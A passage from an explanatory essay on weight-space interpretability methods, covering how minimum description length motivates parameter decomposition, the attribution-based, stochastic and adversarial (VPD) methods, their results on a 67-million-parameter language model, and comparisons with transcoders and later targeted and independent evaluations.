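bits. This determines when two components should count as one. Suppose that C is 1,024, α is 5, and two rank-one components are each active on 100 inputs. Kept apart, they take 15 bits per activation, or 3,000 bits in total. Merged, they form a component of rank two, which takes 20 bits on every input where either of them is active.

| Inputs where both are active | Inputs where at least one is active | Bits if separate | Bits if merged |
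|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 160 | 3,000 | 3,200 |
| 50 | 150 | 3,000 | 3,000 |
| 60 | 140 | 3,000 | 2,800 |

Merging two components saves a 10-bit name whenever both are active and adds 5 bits whenever only one is. It therefore shortens the total description when both are active on more than a third of the inputs where at least one is. If the two are equally frequent, this means that each is active on more than half of the other's inputs. In general, for equally frequent components, that share must exceed 2α / (2α + log₂ C).

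The threshold is 17% with α = 1 and 95% with α = 100. At α = 0 all components merge into one, the original network, and identifying it takes no bits. As α grows without limit, every component keeps a rank of one. Braun and colleagues describe α as setting the resolution of the decomposition. The minimum description length principle therefore doesn't determine how finely to divide the network, because the researcher decides that by choosing α.

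### Components that have nothing to do with the network

Made-up components can have an even shorter description. Suppose a network has a single weight, equal to 1, and two training inputs. Let the first component be 1 and active only on the first input, the second be 1 and active only on the second input, and the third be −1 and never active. The three sum to the true weight, and each message names just one component. The same trick works for a network of any size, with one invented component per training input, which is again a lookup table.

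Braun and colleagues exclude it by requiring that the inactive components be removable in any combination, wholly or partly, without changing the output. In the example, removing only the third component on the first input would make the weight 2 and double the output, so the decomposition fails. This test on the network is not part of the description length, unlike the dictionary bits that had to rule out the lookup table for sparse autoencoders.

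The test also assumes that a network's mechanisms add up in its weights. This held approximately in the toy networks that Braun and colleagues studied, but they consider it an open question for larger ones. According to *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, Chris Olah and others doubt this assumption in a 2025 report.

### Replacing the terms that jump

The number of active components and their ranks change in jumps, as L0 does, so three successive methods train on different substitutes.

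| | Attribution-based (January 2025) | Stochastic (June 2025) | Adversarial (April 2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of active components | Keep the k most influential | Penalise a learned importance | Penalise a learned importance |
| Rank | Penalise singular values | Fix at one | Fix at one, and penalise frequent use |
| Removing inactive components | Estimate the effect from gradients | Remove random amounts | Also search for the most damaging amounts |

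In the attribution-based method, Braun and colleagues use gradients to estimate how much the output depends on each component, and train the k most influential components to reproduce the output on their own. They replace a matrix's rank with the sum of its singular values, each raised to a power below 1. Singular values measure the strengths of the matrix's rank-one parts, so driving the small ones to zero lowers the rank.

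k was hard to choose. One toy network computed 100 functions, of which an input needed one on average. The method spread some functions over several components when k was 1.28 per input, and more often put two functions into one component when k was 1. Each component was also as large as the whole network, which made the method impractical for anything but toy networks.

*Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey, 2025) cuts each matrix into rank-one pieces, which removes the rank term. A small trained network assigns each piece an importance between 0 and 1 on each input. Training multiplies every piece by a random number between its importance and 1, and the output has to stay the same. A piece with an importance of 0 can therefore be multiplied by anything from 0 to 1. The penalty is the sum of the importances, each raised to a power p. This method recovered the known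 mechanisms in the earlier toy networks and in two harder ones where the attribution-based method had failed.

Random removals rarely include the worst combination. Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, found that after training with random removals alone, a search could find removals that made the predictions worse than random guessing. Their adversarial method, VPD, runs such a search during training. It also gradually lowers p, the exponent applied to each importance in the penalty, from 2 to 0.4. At p = 2 an importance of 0.01 adds only 0.0001 to the penalty, which makes training easy. At p = 0.4 it adds 0.16, so the penalty is closer to a count of active pieces.

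### Why frequent use costs more

A rank-one piece can still do more than one thing. If two unrelated mechanisms read the same direction, or write the same one, their sum also has rank one. Counting active pieces gives no reason to separate them, because a combined piece active on 1,000 inputs adds as much to the count as two pieces active on 500 inputs each. Bushnaq and colleagues saw signs of this in their decompositions, where some pieces took part in two unrelated computations depending on the sign of their input.

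They therefore added a penalty that grows slightly faster than the number of uses, roughly n log₂ n for a piece used n times. The combined piece adds 9,967 to the penalty, while the two separate pieces together add 8,969.

Their justification leads to the half-logarithm rule, with n counting only the inputs on which the piece matters. Rounding a piece causes a small error at each use, so a piece the network uses more often must be stored more precisely. If the loss rises with the square of the rounding error, as it did for the coin, each number in the piece needs ½ log₂ n bits plus a constant.

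The other factor of n comes from counting those bits at every use. In a two-part code the sender would describe each piece only once. Separating the mechanisms would then look worse, because each number in the combined piece would take about 5 bits and the corresponding numbers in the two separate pieces would take about 9 bits between them. The penalty makes sense if the reader receives the explanation of each input separately, together with the matrices it mentions. Bushnaq and colleagues present the derivation as motivation and write that they chose the formula largely by trial.

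### A language model with 67 million parameters

VPD was applied to a four-layer language model with 67 million parameters. It decomposed only the 28 million outside the embeddings, which turn words into vectors and back. About 10,000 of the 38,912 available pieces ended up in use, and on average 205 mattered for any one token.

Naming 205 out of 10,000 pieces in a list takes about 2,700 bits, whereas the token itself takes at most 15.6 bits. This would be an impractical way to send text, but it narrows down what a researcher has to look at. The 205 pieces contain at most 790,000 numbers, less than 3% of the 28 million weights. The full set of pieces may contain up to 38 million numbers, more than the weights they replace.

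The original model's loss was 2.71 nats per token. With only the active pieces switched on, it rose to 2.94, the level the original had reached after about 12% of its training. Removing the most damaging combination of inactive pieces that a search could find did more harm. The predictions differed from the original's by 0.83 nats per token after 20 search steps and by 40 after 320. Bushnaq and colleagues don't want complete robustness, because inactive mechanisms add small random errors that normally cancel, and a search can remove just the ones that cancel. But they suspect a much more robust decomposition is possible, and they don't know how much robustness is enough.

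For comparison, they trained transcoders, which imitate a layer using a few active entries from a large dictionary. When they replaced all four feedforward layers at once, VPD raised the loss less than equally sparse transcoders trained in the usual way, to imitate each layer's output. This held whether they measured sparsity by counting active pieces per matrix, pieces per layer or individual numbers.

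That comparison favoured VPD because only VPD was trained on the model's final predictions. When the transcoders were trained on them too, VPD's lead disappeared. In one setting, the best transcoders with 16 active entries raised the loss by 0.23 nats, compared with 0.42 for VPD. However, those transcoders had been trained on clean input from the original model. When their input contained the errors of earlier transcoders, they raised the loss by about 3 nats, while VPD's increase stayed between 0.32 and 0.42 throughout. VPD was therefore closer to what the layers compute, even though the transcoders were better at the task they had been trained on.

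Unlike a dictionary, VPD didn't split its pieces when given extra capacity. As the number of available pieces varied from half to four times the original, the number in use stayed between 6,500 and 7,000 by a stricter count, whereas the number of transcoder entries in use grew with the dictionary. The removal test discourages splitting because, if a mechanism is cut into many specialised copies, the test may still switch on the inactive ones, and their combined output is then too large.

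The pieces themselves were less stable across runs with different random seeds. The most similar input directions had an average cosine similarity of 0.52 and the output directions 0.48, compared with 0.81 for ordinary single-layer transcoders. Bushnaq and colleagues suggest that a network may have many equally good decompositions. If so, the objective can't identify one of them as the network's true parts.

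### Grouping the pieces

Mechanisms that span several matrices have to be put back together after training, which Bushnaq and colleagues do with the formula from 2025. They start with every piece in its own group and merge groups, usually choosing one of the merges that give the shortest description, until merging stops shortening it. The printed formula for a merge counts the inputs on which both groups are active, but to match the description length it should count those on which either is active. Their rule for choosing α agrees with the corrected formula and with the threshold of one half in the example above.

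Bushnaq and colleagues interpret the two terms as messages to different readers. Someone who wants to understand the model on a whole data set receives the list of groups once and then only the names of the active ones, which is the log₂ C term. Someone who wants to understand a single input also needs the matrices, which is the term with α. If α counted the actual bits in those matrices, it would be very large. A rank-one piece of a feedforward matrix in this model has 3,840 numbers, or about 31,000 bits at 8 bits each. With α that large, two pieces would have to be active together more than 99.9% of the time to merge. So α is instead a weight that balances the two readers' needs, and they say they didn't tune it carefully. They also found most single pieces understandable without grouping and rarely used the groups.

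The formula gives every group an equally long name, which is longer than necessary for the common ones. One piece in the model's second layer is active on 99.8% of tokens. An ideal code would need about 0.02 bits per token to say whether it is active, but the formula assigns 13 bits to each use. The penalty on frequent use also counts against common pieces. A reader raised a related concern under *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, the forum post that announced the work. The reader suspected that the circuits most worth understanding, such as those behind deception, might be useful on many tokens, whereas the method looks for pieces that matter on few.

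### Larger models and narrower targets

Decomposing a whole model takes a lot of computation. *Targeted Recovery of Weight-Space Mechanisms From Neural Networks* (Vigouroux and Sharkey, 2026) decomposes only what the model uses on chosen inputs and puts everything else into one large component per matrix, which the objective doesn't count. For CSS code, which sets the appearance of web pages, this took about 7% of the computation of the full decomposition and gave 1,638 pieces.

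They also tried a 12-layer model, which completes "import numpy as" with "np" and "import pandas as" with "pd". They made it swap the two completions by exchanging the output directions of two pairs of pieces, with almost no effect on other text. This is good evidence that the pieces correspond to something in the network, because the training never optimised for such edits. But these are short memorised phrases, and Vigouroux and Sharkey expect facts about the world to be harder to edit.

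They also point out a weakness of rewarding short descriptions. Networks sometimes do the same job in several redundant ways. Listing one of them is enough to reproduce the output, so the objective favours leaving out the others, even though the network uses them.

VPD did poorly in the one outside test on larger models. In *Weights Read and Write Features*, Cao, Pruinelli and Thai (2026) decomposed a single matrix in each of three models. They then gave a language model five text examples, four of which activated the same piece, and asked it to pick the odd one out. VPD's pieces scored 37% on GPT-2 small, 20% on Gemma-2-2B and 22% on Qwen-3-8B, where guessing would score 20%. In Bushnaq and colleagues' own model, the pieces had scored about as well as ordinary transcoders once very small importances were ignored. Cao and colleagues applied the same filter, but the scores on the larger models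 stayed near chance.

Their own method scored between 57% and 68%. It switches each piece on exactly when a matching sparse feature of the activations is present, so the score partly reflects how understandable those features are. It also drops the requirements that the pieces sum to the weights and survive arbitrary removals. VPD needs a lot of tuning for each new model, so a rival's test of one matrix may understate its performance. But nobody has shown that VPD works on a model with billions of parameters.

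### Short parameters and simple computations

Bushnaq and colleagues have a more basic reservation about their objective, which they call "merely a proxy measure". It minimises the description length of the parameters the network uses, but they want short descriptions of what the network computes, including the nonlinear steps between its matrices.

Two rank-one pieces that are active equally often count the same in the objective, even if they affect a feedforward layer very differently. One might pass its signal to a single neuron, which applies one nonlinearity, while the other might pass it to all 3,072 neurons, whose outputs can add up to a complicated curve. The objective also ignores how active pieces combine inside a neuron. With 205 active pieces, about 21,000 pairs could interact, though an early investigation suggested that the interactions are simpler than the worst case.

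Bushnaq and colleagues have no reason to think that rank and frequency are the best proxies for simplicity, and they write that there is no principled, general-purpose measure of how simple a piece is. The learning coefficient is a possible starting point, but in its usual form it measures how freely the weights can vary over the whole data distribution, while a piece needs to be free to vary only on the inputs that don't use it.
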